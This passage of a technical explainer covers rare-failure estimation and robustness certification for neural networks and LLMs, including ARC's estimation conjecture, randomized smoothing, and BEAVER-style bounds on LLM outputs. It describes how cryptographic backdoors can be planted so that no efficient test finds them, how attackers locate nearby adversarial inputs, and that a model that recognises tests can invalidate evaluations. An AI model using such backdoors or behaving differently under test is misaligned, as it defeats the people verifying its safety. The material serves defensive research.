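The theorem limits the error on average over random weights, not for any particular network. For a single network, the estimate can be far off relative to the true value, as it is for the neuron with a 100-bit secret string. For random bits, that neuron's weighted sum has mean −49 and standard deviation 5. The ReLU formula gives an average output of about 3 × 10⁻²³, which is 36 million times the true value of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For the second network, with the lower bias, the formula gives about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, although the output is always zero. Both errors are negligible in absolute terms, but we can't tell from the estimates whether a violation exists.

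The estimate is too high here, but it can also be too low. Someone who knows that the algorithm ignores certain high-order cumulants could design a network in which those cumulants cause the failures. Training might also produce such a network without anyone intending it. ARC acknowledges that particular high-order deviations can become much more important in trained networks, and that the current algorithm does not track them. ARC suspects that the algorithm would need some form of "advice" about which deviations matter, updated with every training step.

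Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights stopped being random. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, and no such formula exists for the photographs or questions that people will send to a deployed model.

### The matching sampling principle

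ARC's reason for expecting progress on trained networks is a conjecture. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls it the matching sampling principle. It holds that every architecture has an estimator that does at least about as well as sampling on any network of that type, if it receives a suitable explanation of the network's structure. For every choice of weights, there should be an explanation no longer than a constant times the length of the weights. For every ε, the estimator should then meet three conditions:

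- It takes no longer than a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, as with 1/ε² samples.
- It is "mechanistic", which means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

If the explanation had to support only one answer, it could contain that answer. The network therefore takes a second input, the context, and the estimator has to be accurate on average over random contexts.

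To see what "mechanistic" means, suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 of the n-bit inputs an estimator checks. A sampling estimate of the network's average output would be near 1. A mechanistic estimator with a default estimate of zero would count only those 100 inputs and return 100/2ⁿ, unless the network's structure gave a reason to expect 1s elsewhere.

ARC defends the principle by arguing that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause in the network. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit outputs 1 on half of its inputs, but the true share is 49%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference, but knowledge of the circuit's structure can replace them. If the difference arises because several gates share an input, the explanation can include that fact. If only ten of the 100 input bits matter, the explanation can list them, and the estimator can check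 all 1,024 combinations.

Knowing a network's structure could also make very rare failures measurable. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples would give a rough estimate of the three probabilities, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸. The explanation would have to establish, not assume, that the conditions are independent, as the separately written aircraft programs showed.

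Even if the principle is true, it guarantees little about rare failures. Suppose p is 10⁻⁹ and the estimator gets as much computing time as a million runs of the network. The principle then allows a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 32 times p, so an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy it. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but this doesn't follow from the principle.

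The principle is also hard to test, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Even if an explanation exists, it may be impossible to find in practice, so a second version of the principle requires an algorithm that builds the explanation during training, in time proportional to the training time. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on this for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

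Finally, the estimator would have to use the explanation without checking it. ARC argues that this is acceptable if the explaining algorithm comes with a proof that it is accurate on average over the randomness of training. Checking the explanation would multiply the estimator's running time by the size of the network's parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is a factor of at least a billion, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

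## Can tests say anything about inputs chosen by an adversary?

The estimates of p concern inputs drawn from D. An attacker instead starts from an input that the network handles correctly and looks for a violation close to it. The attack depends on how near the violations lie, which p doesn't measure. In a network with many input dimensions, violations can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every input.

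### A rare set that is close to almost everything

Suppose a network's input x has d coordinates, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and the violations are all inputs beyond the flat boundary w·x = 4.75, where w is a vector of Euclidean length 1. Then w·x also has a standard normal distribution, whatever d is, so p is about one in a million. The distance from x to the nearest violation is 4.75 − w·x. For 99% of inputs, w·x is above −2.33, so they lie within 7.08 of a violation.

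A distance of 7.08 is short if d is large, because a typical input has length √d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so its typical length is 388. An attacker who moves such an input by 7.08 changes it by less than 2% of its length. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each number changes by 0.018, while the numbers have a standard deviation of 1.

Other shapes only help the attacker. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal probability function Φ from the previous section. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that for any set of violations with probability p, the share of inputs within distance r of the set is at least

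Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r).

The flat boundary gives exactly this share, so every other set of the same probability is close to at least as many inputs. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) summarise earlier results of this kind, which show that a random vector in d dimensions very probably lies within a distance of order √d of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. For a string of a million bits, that means changing on the order of 1,000 bits, or 0.1%.

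The inequality shows that a low p is no evidence against a nearby violation. It doesn't prove that every photograph has one, because photographs don't fill the space of possible images the way Gaussian noise does.

### Why noise misses what a gradient finds

Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 away from a flat boundary beyond which the label is wrong. To cross the boundary, an attacker has to move the image by 0.5 in one particular direction. If that move changes all the numbers equally, each changes by 0.009, or about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

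Random noise of the same length spreads over 3,072 perpendicular directions. Only about 1/55 of its length (√3,072 ≈ 55) typically points towards or away from the boundary, so it moves the image about 0.009 in that direction, when reaching the boundary takes 0.5. Even noise ten times as long crosses the boundary only about once in 66 million tries.

The gradient lists how fast the output changes with each input, and in this example it points directly toward the boundary. One step of length 0.5 along it is enough. If the network is nonlinear, attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. Without the weights, they can still estimate the gradient by changing one input number at a time, which takes 3,073 runs here. Like multilevel splitting, this search fails on the 100-bit network, whose output doesn't indicate which direction to move.

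### Tests that cover every input

A test result also applies to untested neighbours if the output can't change quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance t never changes the output by more than L·t. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the safety margin, which for a classifier is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. If the margin at a tested input is m, the property holds for every input within m/L of it. If every input is within this distance of at least one tested input, the tests prove the property for all inputs, without a confidence level.

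For the small network with output |x₁ − x₂|, L is 2 if we measure distance by the larger of the changes in the two inputs, because changing each input by at most t changes the output by at most 2t. A test at the centre of the unit square gives y = 0, and no point of the square is more than 0.5 away, so this one test proves that y ≤ 1 everywhere in the square.

The same method breaks down with many inputs. With distance measured in this way, a test with margin m covers a cube with sides of 2m/L. The cube of all inputs between 0 and 1 has volume 1, so covering it takes at least

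(L/2m)ᵈ

tests. If L is ten times m, that is 25 tests for two inputs and 3,125 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, it is about 10⁵⁴⁸. A cleverer arrangement doesn't help. If every test has margin m but some input is farther than m/L from all of them, another function with the same L and the same test results has a negative margin at that input.

The tester also has to get L from the weights. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that bounds on L for a whole network tend to be very loose, and that computing the exact rate of change near one input is intractable in general. Some developers therefore build networks with a small, known L, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to models with billions of parameters. One run of such a network can certify a ball around one image. The number of tests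 becomes exponential only when the claim has to cover all possible images.

### What samples support without a Lipschitz constant

A tester who doesn't know L can still use a result that Samuel Wilks published in the 1940s. The tester draws n inputs from D and records the lowest margin. The probability that all n draws miss the lowest 1% of margins is 0.99ⁿ. If at least one draw lands there, at most 1% of D has a margin below the recorded minimum. More generally, with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at most a share 1 − R of D has a margin below the recorded minimum. For R = 99% and 99% confidence, this takes 459 draws, the same number needed to show p ≤ 1% with no failures. Setting both a lower and an upper limit takes 662 draws.

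These tolerance limits allow exceptions anywhere, and an attacker looks for them. If the exceptions have probability 1%, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 99% of Gaussian inputs lie within a distance of 4.65 of one.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses tolerance limits inside a verifier. The tool runs the network on random inputs from the box and uses each neuron's observed range in place of the wider one from interval arithmetic, so fewer neurons count as unstable. Since Wilks's result doesn't limit how far the exceptions fall outside the observed range, the paper adds bounds from extreme value theory. With at least 99% confidence, the tool certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as those ordinary verifiers could prove safe.

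A sampled range can be too narrow, as in the 100-bit network. On random strings, its neuron's weighted sum stays close to −49, and even the highest of 100,000 sampled sums would almost certainly be below −20. A verifier that used this range as a bound would treat the neuron as always off and return "holds", even though the secret string violates the property.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid the covering problem by changing the classifier. They start from any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To label an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x and returns the label that f gives most often to such noisy copies. If f gives label A to a share p of the copies, and p is above 1/2, then g returns A for every input within Euclidean distance

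r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is 1.16.

To prove this, consider how many votes A can lose when an attacker moves the input by δ. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian centred on x + δ, so points ahead of x in the direction of δ become likelier and points behind it become less likely. A loses the most votes if f gives label A to everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and to nothing beyond it. For A to have a share p at x, this boundary must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. The attacker's move brings the centre of the noise closer to it by ‖δ‖, the length of δ. For any f, therefore,

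share of votes for A at x + δ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The right-hand side exceeds 1/2 when ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p), so A keeps its majority. The flat boundary is again the extreme case, but here it limits the damage the attacker can do.

The proof uses nothing about f except p, so it works for a network of any size or design. If the runner-up label has a share p_B, the more general formula is

r = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

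Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and compute the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence.
3. If the limit is above 1/2, report A and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step has to use fresh copies because the first step tends to select a label that came up more often by chance. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get label A, the lower limit on p is 98.9%, and for σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.145. The whole procedure took 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics processor.

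### A universal claim about a different classifier

The certificate covers every input in the ball, including those an attacker finds with full knowledge of f, but it applies only to g. Suppose f returns A everywhere except in a tiny region next to x. The noise almost never lands in that region, so g has a large certified radius, but an attacker can still fool f with a very small change to x.

Users get the protection only if they deploy g, which means running a vote for every answer. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a vote among 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can push an input towards the edge of the certified ball, where the vote is nearly tied, to make the program abstain.

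The certificate can be wrong if the sample is unlucky. *LipNeXt* argues that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that higher confidence would take significantly more computation. But the increase is moderate. If all the copies get the same label, reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes three times as many copies for the same radius. A more serious disadvantage is that smoothing needs thousands of runs per image at any useful confidence, whereas a network with a known Lipschitz constant needs one.

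Developers can also invalidate the certificate by filtering the noisy copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that discards nine out of ten copies, for example because the classifier is unsure about them, and gives label A to 90% of the rest. Moving the input also changes how many copies survive, so the proof requires A's share of all copies, which is only 9%. In one of their examples, the share among survivors gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.1. The share of all copies gives the correct radius of 0.1.

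### How sampling limits the radius

Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which is less than 1. The largest radius that n copies can certify is therefore

r = σ·Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a larger radius requires more copies, because the test must show that a different label is even rarer among them. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and 10σ would take about 9 × 10²³. In practice, the only way to certify much larger radii is to add more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise.

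Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, and later methods have improved on their results. The table shows the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r, for pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Radius r | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
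| 0.5 | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 51% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 33% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | not reported | 29% |

Most of the progress comes from handling the noise better. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) first remove the noise with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. They then train the classifier on images where the diffusion model misjudged the noise badly. The two networks together have about 640 million parameters. Their test covered 100 images, so the 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure runs from about 64% to 82%.

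*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to do both jobs and tests it on 500 images. Certifying an image took 101 seconds with 100,000 copies, while an earlier method that ran a diffusion model repeatedly took 52 minutes with 10,000. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces part of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. Researchers have also adapted smoothing to text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies a safety detector against changes to about two tokens on average.

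### Small changes to every pixel

The number of inputs d matters if an attacker can change every pixel slightly, even though it doesn't appear in the formula for r. Changing each of d numbers by a moves the image by a·√d. Cohen and colleagues illustrate a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet as a change of 255 brightness steps to one pixel, 25 steps to each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps to each of 1,000. But changing every number in an image with 150,528 numbers by a single step moves the image by 1.52, which is outside that radius.

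Robustness studies often allow changes of eight steps to every number. Covering all such changes to an image of this size requires a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything through that much noise. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, so a radius of 1.74 is enough and σ can be as low as 0.46.

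Larger images can tolerate more noise if the additional pixels mostly repeat information. If we enlarge an image from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels, each original pixel becomes a block of 16. Averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large, which exactly offsets the increase in √d. Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument for higher resolutions. The argument is weaker when the additional pixels contain detail that the classifier needs.

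### When the distribution changes

The smoothing theorem limits how much the probability of a violation can rise when the distribution of noisy inputs shifts. For example, if violations have probability one in a million under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around x, and an attacker moves the centre by σ, their probability rises to at most 87 in a million. This calculation assumes Gaussian inputs, and real questions or photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

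A more general bound works for any D. Suppose that under a new distribution D′, no input is more than M times as likely as under D. The new violation probability is then

p′ = Σ D′(x)·ψ(x) ≤ M·Σ D(x)·ψ(x) = M·p.

To guarantee p′ ≤ 10⁻⁶ when M might be 1,000, a tester must show that p ≤ 10⁻⁹ under D, which takes a thousand times as many clean tests as showing p ≤ 10⁻⁶.

For text, M can be enormous even if two groups of users write almost the same way. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If every token can be up to 10% more likely under D′, then M can be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, for texts of 100 tokens. For 500 tokens, M can be about 5 × 10²⁰, which makes the bound M·p useless for any p that testing could establish.

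This worst case combines 500 small increases that all point the same way. If most texts don't change in likelihood that much, an average gives a better bound. Let w(x) = D′(x)/D(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

p′ ≤ √(p · average of w(x)² under D).

If the tokens are independent and the average for a single token is 1.01, the average for 500 tokens is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. With p = 10⁻⁶, the new violation probability is then at most 1.2%. This bound is 12,000 times p, but still informative.

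Neither bound helps against an attacker who always sends the same harmful text x. Here M is 1/D(x), and p is at least D(x) because x is a violation, so M·p is at least 1. A model that can recognise tests and behave differently during them also breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution, even if the questions are the same as in normal use.

### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

A malicious developer could plant violations in a network that only they can trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and their colleagues proved in 2022 that this is possible for every training method, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The developer produces a classifier together with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label. No polynomial-time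 algorithm that submits inputs and reads the labels can find, without the key, even one input on which the classifier differs from an honestly trained one.

The construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, while a public key lets others check signatures but not create them. The classifier treats part of each input, such as the last digits of the numbers in a loan application, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier switches its answer. Random inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so test accuracy stays the same.

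The same holds for someone who can read the weights. In the 100-bit network, the weights revealed the secret string, but here they contain only the verification key. An inspector might notice that the network checks signatures but still couldn't produce a valid signature. A complete verifier would eventually find a trigger, but finding one quickly would mean breaking the signature scheme.

For some networks, Goldwasser and colleagues can also hide that a backdoor exists. One example is a network with one hidden layer of cosine functions, whose weights are random and never trained. The malicious developer draws these weights from a distribution that looks Gaussian but contains a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the label. An efficient algorithm that could tell such a network from an honest one, given all the weights and training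 data, would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies on how hard it is to find a large, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

Every input to the network with the backdoor has a violation nearby, so a sound certifier can never certify that network as robust at that distance. If an efficient certifier often certified honest networks of the same type, someone could use its answers to tell which networks have a backdoor. The theorem rules this out, so the certifier has to return "unknown" for nearly all the honest networks, including any that are robust.

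The practical meaning is less clear for the cosine network, however. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. If so, honest networks of this type aren't robust either, and little is lost if a certifier returns "unknown" for them.

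Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor without this weakness, and it works in deep networks. The first layer multiplies n whole-number inputs by a fixed random matrix to produce a much shorter list of m numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The developer chooses the matrix together with a secret vector z such that x and x + z give almost the same output for every x. As the ratio m/n shrinks, the distribution of this matrix approaches that of an honestly chosen one, so even a tester with unlimited computing power has little chance of detecting the difference. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient attacker without z can find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. This is a different kind of failure, in which the network treats different inputs as the same and could, for example, match a forged image to a genuine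 one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might be able to disable a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. Smoothing does this as long as the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does. But a developer who knows the noise level σ can design a trigger that requires a larger change. A developer who wants a wrong answer for one particular input can also make the network mislabel that input's whole neighbourhood. The noisy copies then get the wrong label, and the certificate guarantees that this label won't change.

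*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids the neighbourhood of x. Its example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The probability that any of the three steps fails is at most 45%, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

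The same approach works for a network if the correct outputs are close to a linear function or a polynomial. The user queries the network at random points that each look like an ordinary input and calculates the answer for x from its outputs. A developer can't corrupt many such points without reducing the network's measured accuracy. The guarantee assumes nothing about the network, but it requires the task to have this simple structure, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions does.

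A defender can also check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game in which the attacker must build a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which. If an efficient algorithm can learn functions of this type from examples, the defender can use the function's outputs on other inputs to predict the correct output, then compare it with the actual one. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size, under cryptographic assumptions. If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible even for much simpler functions.

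The strongest backdoors require control over the weights or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data has less power. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can use the same training to recognise it too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a trigger that no efficient algorithm can learn. The defender still has to obtain those examples, which is difficult if the trigger is rare and nobody has seen it in use.

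## What has been certified for large language models?

A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so any text has some chance of appearing. The claim that a model never writes a forbidden text therefore cannot hold unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. Published certificates for these models concern probabilities instead. Both the user's choice of prompt and the sampling of the answer introduce chance, and a certificate may cover either or both.

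### Searching the most likely answers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) certifies that, for a single prompt and given weights, the probability p that an answer of limited length breaks a rule lies between two calculated limits. A fixed program judges whether an answer breaks the rule. This result has no confidence level because the calculation involves no random draws.

BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers and uses the model's next-token probabilities to calculate the probability of each. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished answer, runs the model once and adds the possible continuations. When an answer is complete, the judge decides whether it breaks the rule. If the violations found so far have total probability V and the permitted answers found so far have total probability S, then the probability p of a violation satisfies V ≤ p ≤ 1 − S, as with the boxes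 of inputs in the section on using the weights.

In a small example, a model is asked to list files and answers with a shell command, and the rule forbids certain dangerous commands. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found permitted answers with a total probability of 58% and a forbidden one with 9%. The other 33% is unresolved, so p is between 9% and 42%.

The limit on the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the model or its vocabulary. Suppose BEAVER stops when no unresolved answer has a probability above 0.001, its tolerance. Partial answers of the same length exclude one another, so fewer than 1,000 of each length can be above the tolerance. For answers of up to 32 tokens, that means fewer than 32,000 runs. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that no other search order reaches the tolerance in fewer runs.

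The limits can still be far apart, because many unlikely answers can add up to a large share. The table shows averages for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 300 prompts that ask it to continue C or C++ code. The last column shows how wide Hoeffding's 99% interval would be if the same runs produced random answers of 32 tokens.

| Tolerance | Runs per prompt | Gap between BEAVER's limits | Width from random testing |
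|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39 points | no useful limit |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 25 points | 54 points |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15 points | 24 points |

BEAVER does better at these budgets, but five times as many runs narrow its gap by less than 40% and the interval from random testing by more than half. If both trends continued, random testing would catch up at about 50,000 runs.

Longer answers are a greater problem. If the most likely token always has a probability of 95%, the most likely answer has a probability of 19% at 32 tokens and 7 × 10⁻¹² at 500 tokens. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop before completing any 500-token answer.

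### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, against three rules. The first forbids 3,294 email addresses from the public Enron archive, the second forbids code that matches any of 64 patterns for insecure C and C++, and the third forbids text that the classifier Detoxify scores as toxic. Answers could have up to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for code and toxicity. A prompt counts as "risky" if p is above 10% and "safe" otherwise.

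A "safe" prompt may therefore still produce a violation in one answer out of ten. To save memory, BEAVER also skipped very unlikely tokens and counted their probability as unresolved. This alone left a gap averaging about two percentage points for code and toxicity, so these settings are unsuitable for showing that failures are rare.

Checking a code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes. With 32 prompts running in parallel, all 300 took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two processors for the largest model.

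For toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method. But that method only adds up the probabilities of the different answers it draws, and ignores how often violations occur among them. On Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER used 595 model runs per prompt, enough to generate 18 complete answers. If six of 18 random answers are toxic, we can conclude with 99% confidence that p, the probability of a toxic answer, is above 10%. Since Gemma's average p on these prompts was at least 68%, counting toxic answers would probably have identified most of the risky prompts with the same number of runs.

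Wadhwa and colleagues selected 300 prompts at random from a larger collection and applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number certified as risky, so that they could draw conclusions about the whole collection. For Gemma-3-12B, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the privacy prompts in the collection make the model output a listed address with a probability above 10%. The lower bounds for the other four models are between 44% and 48%. For toxicity, the lower bounds range from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

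Such an interval counts undecided prompts as not risky, so the true share of risky prompts can exceed its upper end. For Qwen3-4B and toxicity, BEAVER certified 54 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, and left 104 undecided. Counting the undecided prompts as risky gives an upper limit of about 58%, so the true share is between 14% and 58%, at 95% confidence.

### A lower limit when sampling finds nothing

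If random testing finds no violation, the Clopper–Pearson interval starts at zero, whether violations are impossible or just rare. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead search the tree of possible answers for violations. They report a lower bound on the probability that the model's answer to one prompt, under fixed sampling settings, contains a term from a forbidden list. Like BEAVER's bounds, this bound holds with certainty.

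Searching answers in order of probability would take too long to reach rare violations. Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, and use the difference to steer the search towards partial answers that look harmful. Once a partial answer contains a forbidden term, all its continuations are violations, so the method adds its full probability to the limit. The limit remains correct even if poor steering causes the search to miss violations.

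The method was tested on requests for dangerous instructions, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. The lower limit on p was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Phi-4 and about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.2-3B. Plain sampling with the same budget gave 95% intervals of 0 to 26% for Phi-4 and 0 to 5% for Llama-3.2-3B. Together, these results only place p for Phi-4 between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 26%, which shows that a violation is possible but not whether it is common. Each experiment took about an hour on one graphics processor.

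Each forbidden list in these tests contains three terms. An answer counts as harmful if it mentions any of them, even in a warning, and harmful answers that avoid all three are not counted.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. Their version certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did, for example 20 instead of 47 for toxicity in Gemma-3-12B. However, they tested whether p was above 10%, and the method was designed for much rarer violations. BEAVER with a tolerance of 0.001 would never reach an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁷.

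### Programs that write the prompts

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for prompt distributions. A Lumos program picks connected items at random from a graph, turns them into a prompt, sends it to the model and passes the answer to a judge. Each fresh draw gives an independent test, and Lumos calculates a confidence interval from the results. Chaudhary and colleagues say that Amazon has already adopted statistical certification to evaluate its models.

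One certificate concerns how often Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, gives the expected answer in simulated right-turn scenes, as scored by text matching. The 95% confidence interval is 3% to 10% in heavy rain, based on 200 scenes, and 78% to 88% in clear weather.

The expected answer is always that a right turn is possible. In one of the failures, the model advised against turning because of poor visibility, which a careful driver might also do. Another model, Llava-1.5-7B, made a more dangerous mistake when asked whether the car needed to stop. It answered that the road was clear, although a barrier stood in front of the car. It got only 19% to 30% of these braking questions right in clear weather.

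Chaudhary and colleagues also combined Lumos with BEAVER. For each of ten requests for private email addresses, they ran BEAVER on 50 random prompts and averaged its lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe answer, with an allowance for sampling error. For Qwen3-4B, the resulting limits averaged 52% and 76%. They conclude from the upper limit that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private information.

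Sampling one answer per prompt with the model's default settings gave an interval of 94% to 99% for safe answers. The claim therefore depends on how tokens are drawn. BEAVER's bounds apply to the model's unmodified probabilities, but a deployed chatbot may draw its tokens differently.

### A limit for every possible prompt

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) want to keep a specialised chatbot on its topic. They claim that for any prompt, including one written by an attacker, the system gives a particular off-topic answer with at most a stated probability. This claim is also certain, and the judge is the list of off-topic answers it covers.

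The system uses a large model L and a small guide model G, which has learned only from on-topic text and never sees the prompt. For a prompt x, L proposes an answer y with N tokens. The system releases it only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·G(y),

where L(y|x) and G(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer, and k sets how strict the check is. Otherwise L tries again, and after T failed attempts the system declines to answer.

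In one attempt, the probability of releasing y is L(y|x) if y passes the check and zero if it doesn't. Either way it is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), so over T attempts

Pr[answer y to prompt x] ≤ T·2^(kN)·G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so an attacker can't raise the limit by changing the prompt. With k = 5, one attempt and an answer of 20 tokens, the limit is (32 × 0.001)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, if G gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 0.001. If G gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 0.05, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the answer.

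Each of these tiny limits applies to one exact wording, and a vast number of wordings are off topic. The limits for all off-topic answers of 20 tokens add up to 2¹⁰⁰ times the total probability that G assigns to those answers. To guarantee that the chance of getting any such answer is below one in a million, G's total would have to be below 10⁻³⁶, which no test could confirm. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable, and instead certify the individual answers in a test set.

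The difference matters in their example of a service that receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. They recommend limiting the probability of each answer in the test set to about 10⁻⁹. If the set contains 1,000 answers, these limits add up to one in a million, which would allow about 300 off-topic answers a year.

The system for medical questions combined Llama-3-8B with a guide of 184 million parameters. When the check rejected 10% of proper medical answers, 95% of the off-topic test answers had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. Keeping the limit below 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic test answer meant rejecting 15% of proper answers and lowered the PubMedQA benchmark score from 73.4% to 66.7%. At 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%.

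The guide doesn't take the question as input, so it can't distinguish "once a year" as a good answer about filing tax returns from the same words as a bad answer about showering. Emde and colleagues also expect it to confuse similar sentences that have opposite meanings. The method can therefore keep a chatbot on topic, but it can't ensure that the chatbot's advice is safe.

### Certifying a detector instead of the model

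Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of an input, can certify the filter that guards a model. Chen and colleagues claim that, at a chosen confidence level, a smoothed safety detector still flags a harmful prompt after any change to at most d of its tokens. The claim does not cover the model's answers.

Suppose smoothing replaces each token with a blank with probability β. With probability βᵈ, the blanks cover all d tokens that the attacker changed, and the detector sees the same text as it would have without the attack. If it flags a share p_A of the copies of the original prompt, it therefore flags at least

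p_A − (1 − βᵈ)

of the copies of the changed one. For β = 0.9 and p_A = 0.99, a majority is certain for up to six changed tokens. The detector then has to recognise a harmful prompt with nine tenths of its tokens missing.

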